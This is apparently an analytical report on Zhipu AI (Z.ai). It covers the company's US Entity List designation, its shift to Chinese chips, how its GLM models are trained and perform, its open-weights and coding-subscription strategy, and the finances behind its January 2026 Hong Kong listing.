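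The spending figures support Zhipu's claim in one respect. Zhipu spent 21% more on research computing in the six months after its Entity List designation than in the six months before, so its suppliers had not cut it off. Higher prices may account for some of the increase. No supplier received more than 13.4% of Zhipu's total purchases in that half-year, so the loss of any one supplier could not have stopped its work.

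### The condition attached to the claim

The directors' assumption about US rules was already uncertain when they made it, because the US government had only suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to all of Zhipu's subsidiaries.

Renting computing power has also become less secure. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend export controls to cloud computing, and Zhipu acknowledges in its prospectus that such a law could harm the company. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported restrictions on computing outside China. If these apply to machines Zhipu rents, the directors' condition no longer holds.

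Zhipu moved to Chinese chips, but these may also be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US rules, because their design or manufacture relied on American technology. It said anyone using them without permission risked penalties, though Washington can do little to enforce this against a Chinese company using Chinese servers.

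### The move to Chinese chips

Work on Huawei's chips began well before the Entity List designation. The GLM team had already used them to train CodeGeeX, its coding model, in 2022. The public record since then is mostly about running models:

| Model | Date | Role of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| GLM models | August 2025 | Able to run on Huawei's Ascend and Kirin |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Able to run on Cambricon and Moore Threads |
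| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Trained on Huawei's Ascend, according to Zhipu |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Able to run on seven Chinese makes; no claim about training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Served to users entirely on Chinese chips; no claim about training |

Ascend chips go into AI servers and Kirin chips into phones and laptops, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Zhipu called its work with Huawei a "major breakthrough", though the fact that a model can run on a chip does not mean many customers run it there.

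GLM-Image, an image generator, is the only 2026 model with a clear claim to training on domestic hardware. Zhipu said it used Huawei servers and MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models, for the whole process. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* describes it as China's first fully domestically trained AI model, but that overlooks CodeGeeX. GLM-Image is small, with about 16 billion parameters compared with 744 billion for GLM-5, and part of it started from an older Zhipu language model. It shows that Zhipu can train a useful model on Huawei chips, but is weak evidence that the company could train a flagship on them.

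Reuters reported that Chinese chips were used for "inference" with GLM-5, which means running the finished model, and Zhipu's own announcement listed them as chips for deploying it. Some accounts nevertheless say that GLM-5 was also trained entirely on Huawei chips. One of them, a Hugging Face article entitled *GLM-5*, adds that Zhipu used MindSpore for the training and credits the report to Reuters. This may be a mix-up with GLM-Image, since the article describes the same chips and software.

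Zhipu probably still trains its largest models at least partly on foreign chips. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes the company's success with Chinese chips but discusses only running models on them, not training them. If Zhipu had trained a flagship model on Chinese chips, it would likely have promoted that there.

### Why running a model is easier to move

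GLM-5's weights can fit into about 750 gigabytes, but training a model of that size by the usual method takes about 12 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also hold the latest corrections to the parameters and running averages of earlier corrections.

Training also requires much closer coordination between chips than running a model for the public does. A company running a model makes many copies, each on one server or a small group of servers, and if one fails, the others take over its work. In training, thousands of chips work on a single copy and combine their corrections after every step, so one faulty chip or slow connection can delay all the others.

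Mistakes are also harder to find during training. After moving a finished model to a new chip, engineers can compare its answers with those it gave on the old one. During training there is no finished model to compare with, and a small numerical error can build up for weeks. Numerical errors had spoiled some of GLM-130B's trial runs even on Nvidia chips, which have mature software.

However, training by reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. The model attempts a task many times before the software adjusts its parameters. Zhipu could run the attempts on Chinese chips and adjust the parameters on other chips, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

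Running a large model on Chinese chips still took considerable work. Zhipu identified the chips' limited memory and slow access to it as the main problem, especially when a user submits a million tokens at once. For GLM-5.3-Flash, its engineers wrote software that does extra calculation so that the chips move less data. They also divided the work among three groups of machines, one to process images, one to read the user's request, and one to write the answer. These and other changes tripled performance on the same hardware.

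According to Zhipu's own measurements, by August 2026 it was running models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. The 80% includes savings from better software and models as well as from the chips. Zhipu also said that Chinese chips now offered value comparable to mainstream imported ones for coding.

Zhipu must be renting most of those chips. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was RMB 390.6 million, most of which went on buying another company. Even the full amount would come to less than RMB 4,000 for each of 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an AI chip.

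### The shortage of early 2026

Zhipu ran short of computing power before it had this capacity. In January 2026 it limited new sign-ups for the GLM Coding Plan, its subscription for programmers, to 20% of existing levels because users complained of poor performance, according to 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*, a reposted news item. It also promised to crack down on "malicious" use.

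GLM-5's release on 12 February worsened the shortage. Zhipu raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30% that day, according to *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026). Traffic surged within hours, and users faced queues and slow responses. Zhipu had added Chinese chips several times, but by 16 February it was publicly asking companies to supply more computing power, according to *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (CnTechPost, 2026).

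Hsiao reports in *Z.ai apology over GLM-5 rollout highlights operational risks for AI firms* that users were also angry about billing, usage limits and the way existing subscribers moved to GLM-5. Zhipu apologised on 21 February, admitting that its rules had been unclear, that it had given users access to GLM-5 too slowly and that it had designed the upgrade badly. It then offered refunds and compensation.

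Soon afterwards, the shares fell 22.76% in a day while the Hong Kong market rose, according to The Standard's *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*. They were still well above their level at the start of February, so some investors may have been taking profits. The fall is poor evidence of the Entity List's effect, since investors had known about the designation for more than a year.

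In August Zhipu reopened the Coding Plan to all users. By then its platform was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and the average price had roughly doubled. The worst of the shortage had evidently passed, though Zhipu still described computing power as scarce worldwide.

### Three possible causes

The surge in demand best explains the timing of the shortage. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for a year before it restricted sign-ups, and the worst delays began within hours of a popular release. Almost any supplier would struggle to serve so many new users at once.

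US chip controls, which have restricted sales to all of China since 2022, help explain why Zhipu could not rent more of the best chips there. TechCentral notes that Washington issued new controls around the time it added Zhipu to the Entity List. The sign-up limits were also part of a wider shortage among Chinese AI companies, many of which were not on the list.

The designation probably contributed less, because the most powerful chips were already restricted and Zhipu could rent others. Its effect is clearer with chips that US rules allow other Chinese companies to buy. Until April 2025, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the US limits, without a licence. Selling it directly to Zhipu after the designation in January would have been legally risky at best. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to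 approved Chinese customers, but licence applications to supply Zhipu still faced a presumption of denial.

The designation therefore puts Zhipu at a greater disadvantage to its competitors when Washington relaxes the general controls. Beijing reduces this disadvantage by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips, and Zhipu may be able to rent chips that others have bought. There is no public estimate of how much more computing Zhipu would have had in February 2026 if it had never been put on the Entity List.

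### Documented and inferred effects

According to Zhipu's prospectus, American investors could not buy shares in its Hong Kong offering because the company was on the Entity List. Zhipu also introduced procedures to avoid breaching US export rules, but warned that it could not guarantee they would work.

Taiwan has also restricted exports to Zhipu. By late April 2026, the company was on Taiwan's Strategic High-Tech Commodities Entity List, according to OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists. Taiwanese companies need a government permit to send controlled goods to anyone on that list. This could matter because Taiwan makes many of the world's AI chips and servers, and some Taiwanese products contain too little American technology for the US rule to cover them. No blocked shipment to Zhipu is on public record, and the database does not show whether Taiwan acted on its own evidence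 or followed the United States.

The designation's effect on foreign partners has to be inferred. No partner is known to have left because of it, although MLex had predicted that it would damage cooperation. In December 2025 Zhipu still counted several global consumer electronics makers among its partners and had joint laboratories with universities around the world. Companies that decided not to approach Zhipu at all would not appear in such a list.

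The effect of customers' compliance checks is also hard to measure. Zhipu appears on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which many companies search before they sign a contract. A company that finds a match has to work out what it may send to Zhipu, and a cautious one may choose another supplier. The growth in cloud revenue suggests that such losses did not hold the business back much, though it might have grown faster without them.

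The designation may also have hastened Zhipu's move to Chinese chips, since a company on the Entity List has good reason to prefer suppliers that the US government cannot easily block. But the general chip controls, Chinese government policy and the shortage of computing also encouraged the move, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that were not on the list adapted their models to Huawei's chips too.

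## April–December 2025: open weights, the Z.ai brand and overseas developers

In 2024 Zhipu had almost no business with foreign developers and kept about half of its models private. Li Zixuan, who runs product development for Z.ai, told the physicist Steve Hsu in a 2025 podcast interview that this made it impossible to work with American companies that host or test models. By the end of 2025, Zhipu was giving away the weights of its best language models and selling a subscription to programmers around the world.

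Zhipu's download page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), dates a new set of models with up to 32 billion parameters to 14 April 2025. Zhipu released them under the MIT licence and opened a free chatbot at a new address, z.ai. Its announcement, *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance* (2025), already called the company "Z.ai (formerly Zhipu)". In July, Zhipu adopted Z.ai as its international brand and released a new flagship model, GLM-4.5, under the same licence. It launched a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, in September.

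### What the MIT licence changed

Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, copy, alter and sell a model, or build it into a private product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. It has none of the conditions in Zhipu's earlier licences, such as GLM-130B's ban on commercial and military use or the questionnaire that companies had to fill in for ChatGLM-6B.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *GLM-4.5*, called the older terms "janky" and pointed out that they were not open source. A foreign company's lawyers would have had to study them, whereas most software companies already use programs under the MIT licence. But the change meant Zhipu no longer learned from the questionnaire which companies were using its models.

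Zhipu's releases were about as open as those of its Chinese competitors. Willison (2025) listed the Chinese models released that July and found that Alibaba's Qwen models used the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as Zhipu's. Only Moonshot's Kimi K2 had an unusual licence, a modified version of MIT. Zhipu also published some of its training software but not its training data, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers release both.

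### How GLM-4.5 works

GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report by a team from Zhipu and Tsinghua, describes a mixture of experts, a design also used in Wu Dao 2.0. Most layers contain 160 experts, or groups of parameters. For each token, these layers use the eight experts that seem most useful, plus one more that they use for every token.

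This cuts the calculation for each token to roughly an eleventh of what it would be if all the parameters were active, but the computer still has to hold all 355 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. Willison ran it on his laptop.

The team calls GLM-4.5 its first mixture-of-experts model. Li Zixuan, however, spoke of Wu Dao 2.0, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, as Zhipu's own. The team's account fits the record better, because Wu Dao 2.0 belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

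GLM-4.5 learned in four stages:

1. In pre-training, it learned to predict text from web pages, books, papers and code. The team discarded the worst web pages and showed the model the best ones more than three times. With source code, the model also had to fill in missing middle sections, an exercise much like the blank-filling that gave GLM its start.
2. In mid-training, it studied material closer to its future work, such as whole software projects, records of how programmers fixed faults, worked solutions to maths problems, and simulated sessions in which an AI agent used tools. The longest text it could handle grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.
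3. The team then trained separate specialist models for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general conversation.
4. Finally, a single model learned from millions of the specialists' answers. Some included long reasoning and others didn't, so the finished model could either think a problem through or reply at once.

The first two stages of GLM-4.5's training used 23 trillion tokens. According to Zhang (2025), 15 trillion were general text and 8 trillion concentrated on code, reasoning and agents. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, GLM-4.5 took about 14 times as much computation to train as GLM-130B, although it uses only a quarter as many parameters on each token.

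The team generated some of the training data with other language models, using "existing LLMs" for examples of tool use and an unnamed reasoning model for written solutions. Li Zixuan also said that Zhipu had studied Manus, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and tried to "replicate the trajectory", or its sequence of steps. He may have meant copying Manus's output or getting GLM to work in a similar way. These statements are consistent with the US agencies' later accusation that Zhipu copied abilities from American models, but they don't prove it, because the team didn't identify the models it used.

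### Learning from its own attempts

For coding, the team collected bug reports from GitHub, along with tests that a correct fix must pass. During reinforcement learning, the model tries to fix the same bug several times, and each attempt is automatically run against the tests.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. In symbols, attempt *y* changes the parameters in the direction that raises log P(*y*), multiplied by *r*(*y*) − *r̄*, where *r*(*y*) is its reward and *r̄* the average reward. (The formula printed in the technical report omits the probability, and without it the differences always add up to zero.)

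If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. Partway through the reasoning exercises, the team therefore switched to very hard problems, which the model had failed all eight times but had solved at least once in 512 tries. In an experiment with a smaller model, scores on a maths contest kept rising after this switch, while the scores of a model given only moderately hard problems levelled off.

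To use a tool, a language model writes a command, such as a request for tomorrow's weather in Beijing, and other software carries it out. In the simplest training exercises, GLM-4.5 earned a reward only if its command matched the correct one exactly. In harder ones, it had to complete a whole task, sometimes with another language model playing the customer. It was also trained to search the web for answers to difficult questions. The team generated some of the questions by following chains of facts through knowledge graphs, the kind of database that Zhipu's founders had worked on at Tsinghua.

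Some attempts take much longer than others, so chips can sit idle until the slowest finish. The training software Zhipu published includes Slime, a program it wrote to let some chips keep producing attempts while others update the model.

### GLM-4.5's results

Zhipu ran 12 tests in July 2025 and ranked GLM-4.5 third overall among the models it compared. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

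| Test | GLM-4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI o3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 64.2 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Terminal-Bench: working through typed commands | 37.5 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 25.0 |
| BFCL v3: calling tools correctly | 77.8 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 71.1 |
| BrowseComp: finding obscure facts online | 26.4 | 14.7 | 49.7 | 7.9 |

The team wrote that its new models beat existing open models "across the board", but its own table shows Kimi K2 slightly ahead of GLM-4.5 at repairing software. GLM-4.5 was still very good for its size, with about a third as many parameters as Kimi K2.

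Zhipu also had people test the models on 52 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GLM-4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on 21 tasks, worse on 26 and equally well on five, which is too few tasks to show which model is better. It beat another Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder, on 42 tasks, a difference too large to put down to chance. Zhipu chose the tasks, but it published the full record of each attempt, so outsiders could check the judgements.

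The team reported a safety score of 89.9% on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activities. A model can pick the acceptable answers in such a test and still give dangerous instructions to someone who asks for them.

### GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7

GLM-4.6, released at the end of September 2025, raised the input limit from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000, so it could process more of a large software project at once. GLM-4.7 followed in late December, about two weeks before Zhipu's stock market listing. It could retain its reasoning between steps of a coding session, where earlier models had to work out the problem again.

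GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 were about the same size as GLM-4.5, so their gains came mainly from further training. In Zhipu's own tests, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose from 64.2% for GLM-4.5 to 68.0% for GLM-4.6 and 73.8% for GLM-4.7. Zhipu also had uses besides programming in mind. In an interview about GLM-4.6 carried by The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, Li Zixuan discussed role-play, in which the model plays a character. By February 2026, Zhipu had a newer model, which *GLM-5* compared against GLM-4.7 as a baseline.

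### Making money from a free model

Zhipu earns nothing when someone downloads GLM or pays another company to run it. SiliconFlow, one such host, lists GLM-4.7 at $0.42 per million input tokens and $2.20 per million output tokens, while Zhipu charged $0.60 and $2.20. Li Zixuan estimated that Zhipu gets "maybe 5% or 10%" of all the business in services built on GLM. This can only be a guess, since he also said the company cannot trace what other hosts do with its models.

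He argued that giving models away enlarges the market enough to make Zhipu's small share worth having. Free models also brought publicity the company badly needed. Its X account, run by Li Zixuan, had only about 13,000 followers, and an unpromoted post got around 1,000 views. American companies hosting GLM could introduce it to far more developers, some of whom might then buy from Zhipu. He said foreign customers also lowered Zhipu's costs by keeping its machines busy when few people in China were using them.

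The Coding Plan gave developers a reason to pay Zhipu directly. Subscribers pay a fixed fee to use GLM in a coding tool, which can be Anthropic's Claude Code. The South China Morning Post gave the price as 20 yuan a month, or about $3. The newsletter aiproem summed up the policy as "If Anthropic charges $200, we charge 200 yuan", which is about a seventh as much. Fixed fees are risky at these prices because a programmer who leaves an agent running all day can easily cost more than the subscription brings in, so Zhipu needed many subscribers who used much less than their limit.

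### How many developers came

The Coding Plan grew quickly. On 2 December 2025, Bloomberg's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China's First AI IPO* reported that developer tools and models were generating annualized revenue of more than RMB 100 million ($14 million). Parameter, retelling the story, reported that the plan had 150,000 users. If those users accounted for all of that revenue, each paid an average of about RMB 56 a month, so many must have chosen more than the cheapest option. Knowledge Atlas Technology later reported more than 242,000 paying developers in total in its 2025 results.

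None of these figures shows how many subscribers lived outside China. Press reports in November 2025 described a tenfold increase in Zhipu's foreign users, but the total may still be small if there were very few to begin with. Parameter also reported that the company's platform had 2.7 million paying customers. Zhipu reported four million registered users the following March, so the 2.7 million were almost certainly registered users, most of whom paid nothing.

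The foreign share of Zhipu's revenue is also unclear. Foreign customers accounted for 11.6% of its on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025, which China Daily (2026) misreported as their share of total revenue. The figure excludes foreign developers who paid for the cloud service, and it predates the Coding Plan.

Usage on OpenRouter is better evidence of foreign interest. OpenRouter is an American service that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, and Zhipu says GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 were among the ten most used there. OpenRouter counts GLM tokens no matter which company hosts the model, so a high rank shows that developers liked the model but not how much Zhipu earned. OpenRouter's users are also more willing than most companies to switch to a cheap new model.

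### Whether it paid

Zhipu's cloud business improved sharply after GLM-4.5 came out. Its gross margin was −0.4% in the first half of 2025 but 18.9% for the whole year. That works out to about 22% in the second half, on revenue of RMB 161 million, more than five times first-half revenue.

Zhipu credited the better margin to more efficient computing, greater scale, higher prices and its new coding subscriptions. But subscriptions cannot have brought in most of its cloud sales. Companies normally recognise subscription revenue gradually over the period it covers, and Zhipu recognised only RMB 56.4 million of its 2025 revenue that way, less than a third of that total. Most of the rest probably came from customers who paid by the token, including large Chinese internet companies.

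The better margin is encouraging for the open-weights strategy, but the models also improved, so it is hard to tell how much giving them away helped. Zhipu might have sold as much access to a closed GLM-4.5, though fewer people outside China would have heard of it. The cloud business's gross profit was also still tiny, at RMB 36 million for the year, or about four days of research and development spending.

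### Why Zhipu changed course

Zhipu's Li Zixuan said the company opened up more of its models because the popularity of DeepSeek, Qwen and other open models gave it a chance to become known abroad. *Chinese AI Developer Zhipu's First Half Revenue Grew Fourfold* partly credits DeepSeek with the growth in Chinese demand for AI that lifted Zhipu's sales in early 2025.

Competition in China was another reason. Li Zixuan called 2024 "very hard" for Zhipu, because Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek had more money and computing power. Selling to Chinese businesses also took a lot of work, because Zhipu had to approach them one by one, while in his view American customers simply subscribed. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said the low prices would help the company win users around the world.

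According to Li Zixuan, state support did not remove this commercial pressure. He said that the government offered some help but did not "bring customers to us", and that Zhipu had to compete for resources. That is hard to reconcile with the RMB 61 million contract for city projects in Hangzhou and the billions that state-linked funds had invested by then. But it is plausible for the developer business, since Chinese cities can do little to persuade overseas programmers to use GLM.

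Outsiders have suggested other motives. Synced's *Zhipu.AI’s Open-Source Power Play* (2025) described the April releases as preparation for a possible stock market listing, and a growing foreign business would have appealed to investors. Open Source For You's *Zhipu Pushes Open Source AI Strategy As GLM-4.7 Gains US Coding Demand* pointed out that it is harder to cut customers off from an open model, which was an advantage for a company on the US Entity List.

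The new name may also have helped Zhipu distance itself from its blacklisting by Washington three months before the z.ai site opened, though the company has not given this as a reason. It told aiproem that foreigners found "Zhipu" hard to pronounce and that it had been able to buy the z.ai address. When it launched the Coding Plan, it gave its location as Singapore, where it has an office, which suggests that it did not want to emphasise its Beijing base. But it also announced itself as "formerly Zhipu", which suggests that it was not trying to hide its past. The new brand made no legal difference, since the US restrictions apply to the listed companies whatever name they trade under.

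## April 2025–January 2026: the Hong Kong listing and what the prospectus disclosed

To help fund its rapid spending, Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion on 8 January 2026 by selling shares in Hong Kong. The listing required it to publish several years of detailed accounts.

### From a mainland listing to Hong Kong

Zhipu first prepared to list on the mainland. It became a joint-stock company on 26 March 2025, and in April it began the "tutoring" that mainland regulators require, in which an investment bank trains managers in the duties of a listed company. It then switched to Hong Kong, filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) on 3 July for a listing there.

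Speed is the most likely reason for the change. Shanghai's technology market had admitted few loss-making companies for about two years, and only in June 2025 did regulators announce that they would extend its rules for such companies to AI companies. Hong Kong already had a suitable listing route.

Zhipu was also running out of other ways to raise money. Mak, a Reuters columnist, wrote that private capital had become hard to raise as American investors withdrew from China, while government money was going to "hard tech" such as semiconductors. The point about government money doesn't fit Zhipu well, since state-linked funds supplied most of its last private round. But those funds would have had to invest that much every year to keep up with its spending.

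The central government could have delayed or stopped the Hong Kong listing, because a mainland company cannot list abroad until the CSRC, China's securities regulator, accepts its filing. The CSRC accepted Zhipu's on 15 December. This is weak evidence that the government gave Zhipu special treatment, because the CSRC accepted many other companies' filings too.

Four days later Knowledge Atlas Technology named CICC, Huatai, BOCOM International, Guotai Junan and China Merchants Securities to coordinate the offering. Each bank's main shareholder is a state-owned group, as is common among large Chinese investment banks. This state ownership gave none of the banks a vote in Zhipu.

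### Listing without a profit

Under the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary rules, a company without profits needs annual revenue of at least HK$500 million to list. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was worth about HK$340 million. It listed instead under Chapter 18C, which the exchange added to its rules in 2023 for "specialist technology companies" in fields such as AI, advanced hardware and new energy.

Chapter 18C has a separate category for companies that already sell their products. They need revenue of only HK$250 million, but must also spend at least 15% of their operating budget on research and meet a minimum market value, which Zhipu's prospectus gives as HK$6 billion. Research took about 80% of Zhipu's operating spending in 2024, and the offer price valued the company at more than eight times the minimum.

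The exchange treats companies that list under Chapter 18C as risky, and Zhipu had to warn buyers that such shares can be volatile and overvalued because the companies are hard to value. Chapter 18C also limits how much of an offering goes to the general public. According to the formal notice of the offering, the public would get 5% of the shares on offer at first, 10% if they applied for at least ten times that number, and 20% if they applied for at least 50 times that number.

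### The offer

Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new H shares, or 8.5% of the company after the offering, at a fixed price of HK$116.20. The shares were worth about HK$4.35 billion in total, the figure given by Linklaters (2026), Zhipu's law firm for the offering. After fees and other costs, Zhipu expected to keep HK$4.17 billion.

At that price, all 440,230,190 shares were worth HK$51.2 billion. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives HK$51.8 billion, which matches the total with the 5,612,900 extra shares that the banks had an option to make Zhipu issue. With those shares, Zhipu could have raised about HK$5 billion. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) lists 215,701,705 registered H shares throughout January. That equals the new shares plus 178,282,205 older shares converted into H shares, so it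 did not yet include the extra shares.

The offering reduced the controlling shareholder group's stake from 33.03% to 30.22%, just above the exchange's 30% threshold for control. If the banks had used the option in full, the stake would have fallen to 29.8%, below the threshold.

Eleven cornerstone investors bought 69% of the offering, committing over HK$2.98 billion, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. A cornerstone investor agrees to buy a fixed amount before an offering opens and is guaranteed the shares in return. In Hong Kong, it normally has to keep them for at least six months.

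Caixin names three of them: the insurer Taikang Life, Shanghai Gaoyi Asset Management, and "GF Management", probably the mutual fund company GF Fund Management. Taikang and Gaoyi are private, and GF's parent is a listed broker with some state-owned shareholders but no controlling one, so none of the three is a state-linked fund in the sense used for Zhipu's earlier investors. The other eight could still have brought in state money.

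Demand from other institutions is harder to judge. Caixin's *Three Tech IPOs Debut in Hong Kong With Mixed Performances* (2026) reports that some stayed away because they thought the price too high. But the cornerstone investors' purchases and the public's minimum portion also left them at most about 9.9 million shares to buy, and only 4.3 million if public demand was high enough to trigger the 20% rule.

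A US Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, kept American investors out of the offering. It bars Americans from buying unlisted shares in an AI company on the Entity List but exempts publicly traded shares, so they could buy Zhipu's H shares as soon as trading began. The money from those later purchases would have gone to other shareholders rather than to Zhipu.

### The first day

Zhipu's shares opened at HK$120 on 8 January and briefly fell below the offer price before recovering, according to Zhou in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong as AI firms seek*. Reports differ on the closing price, which Lv (2026) gives as HK$130.60, up 12.4%, in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, while Cha gives HK$131.50, up 13.2%, in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*.

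The higher figure, HK$131.50, is very probably right. *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026), which was updated almost five hours after trading ended, also gives that price. Hong Kong sets its official closing price in a short auction after 4 p.m., so the lower figure may be the last price before the auction. At HK$131.50, the whole company was worth HK$57.9 billion.

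Zhipu's start was modest compared with those of two other technology companies that listed the same day. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX and the surgical robot maker Edge Medical both opened more than 30% above their offer prices, Caixin reported.

The first day's price is a weak guide to what Zhipu was worth, because so few shares could trade that a small change in demand could move the price a long way. Existing shareholders and cornerstone investors could not sell yet, which left about 11.8 million shares, or 2.7% of the company, available to trade.

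### Revenue, spending and losses

Zhipu's prospectus covers three and a half years. The figures are in millions of yuan:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| Selling and marketing | 15.1 | 101.2 | 387.5 | 208.6 |
| General and administration | 32.3 | 66.3 | 133.6 | 185.2 |
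| Increase in the value of investors' redeemable shares | 45.2 | 161.5 | 468.9 | 429.3 |
| Loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |

Revenue more than doubled each year, but research spending grew much faster. In 2024, Zhipu spent about seven yuan on research and lost nine and a half for every yuan of revenue. Zhipu would have made a loss even without research spending, because selling and marketing alone cost more than its revenue.

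Zhipu spent RMB 1,552.8 million on computing services in 2024, or 71% of its research spending, so it could lose staff and still spend more on research. Caixin reported that the workforce fell from nearly 1,000 to around 800 by the middle of 2025, yet research spending in the first half of that year was 86% higher than a year before.

Zhipu lost more than 12 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, compared with more than 27 in the first half of 2024, although its total loss grew. The ratio for the first half of 2025 was worse than for the whole of 2024, but Zhipu earns most of its revenue late in the year. For all of 2025, the company, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, later reported revenue of RMB 724.3 million and a loss of RMB 4,718.2 million, or about 6.5 yuan for each yuan of revenue.

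State-linked funds helped Zhipu far more by buying its shares than governments did through subsidies. Zhipu recorded RMB 34.8 million of government grants as deferred income in 2024, equal to 1.6% of that year's research spending. Its reduced tax rates were worth little because it had no profits.

The offer price valued Zhipu at HK$51.2 billion, about 150 times its 2024 revenue, which reflected expectations of enormous growth. Frost & Sullivan forecast that Chinese institutions would spend RMB 90.4 billion on large language models in 2030, up from RMB 4.7 billion in 2024. If the market grew nineteenfold as forecast and Zhipu kept its 6.6% share, the company would earn about RMB 6 billion in revenue from it, and the valuation would be about eight times that. Mak thought the odds were "heavily stacked" against public investors.

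### Why Zhipu owed more than it owned

At the end of June 2025, Zhipu had assets of RMB 5.1 billion and liabilities of RMB 11.3 billion. Most of the liabilities were shares it had sold to investors, so the RMB 6.2 billion shortfall was a weaker sign of impending bankruptcy than it would normally be.

Those investors had redemption rights, so they could require Zhipu to buy back their shares. International accounting rules treat such an obligation as a debt because the company cannot refuse to pay cash if investors redeem. Zhipu had to record the most it might have to pay, and this amount grew over time.

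Suppose an investor pays RMB 100 for shares and can demand the money back after a year with 8% interest. The company spends RMB 60 on computing and keeps RMB 40. At the end of the year it has assets of RMB 40 and a debt of RMB 108, so its net assets are −RMB 68. If the investor then gives up the right to a refund, the company's cash stays the same, but the RMB 108 debt becomes part of shareholders' equity and net assets rise to RMB 40.

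The same thing happened at Zhipu when it listed. Its recorded debt to investors had grown by RMB 9.1 billion between the start of 2023 and June 2025. Without that increase, its net assets in June 2025 would have been about RMB 3 billion instead of −6.2 billion. Zhipu kept recording the debt until the listing because the investors' redemption rights could still have come back into force.

The yearly growth of this debt also counted as a loss, though Zhipu paid no cash for it. It made up RMB 468.9 million of the 2024 loss. Excluding this and the cost of shares given to staff, Zhipu calculated an "adjusted" loss of RMB 2,465.6 million, so about five sixths of the total loss came from running the business.

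The listing removed the debt but not the accumulated losses. Under Chinese law, Zhipu must make up those losses from later profits before it can pay a dividend, and it told investors not to expect one in the foreseeable future.

### How long the money would last

In the prospectus, Zhipu estimated how long it could keep going without the proceeds of the offering. At the end of October 2025, it had RMB 8,943.1 million in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. In the first half of the year, it had used an average of RMB 327.3 million a month:

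8,943.1 ÷ 327.3 = 27.3 months

That would have taken Zhipu to early 2028. Including all the net proceeds of the offering, about RMB 3,785 million, the same calculation gives 38.9 months. Including only the tenth set aside for general purposes gives 28.5 months.

The calculation depends on spending staying level. Zhipu assumed that its workforce would not grow much, especially in research, and that it would make no large investments or equipment purchases. Its past spending gave little support for this, having risen from RMB 105.9 million a month in 2023 to RMB 194.5 million a month in 2024. Between 2024 and early 2025, monthly spending grew by roughly 6% a month. If it had kept growing at that rate from November 2025, the RMB 8,943.1 million would have run out in less than 17 months.

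Bank credit, the other weak point, probably made up about RMB 5 billion of the total, and Zhipu would have to repay whatever it borrowed, with interest. The rest of the total would have lasted about a year.

Zhipu was too cautious in one respect, because its monthly figure includes money it put into wealth-management products, which it can sell again. Its operations alone used RMB 221 million a month. At that rate, the same funds would last about 40 months, not counting rent and equipment.

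The assumption of level spending held through the second half of 2025. The full-year results put research spending for that half at about RMB 1,586 million, almost the same as in the first, although the workforce had grown again, to 937 by December. The assumption faced a much harder test in February 2026, when demand for GLM-5 exceeded the company's computing supply. Computing is the hardest cost for Zhipu to hold down, because it needs more of it both to train better models and to serve more customers.

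### What Zhipu planned to do with the proceeds

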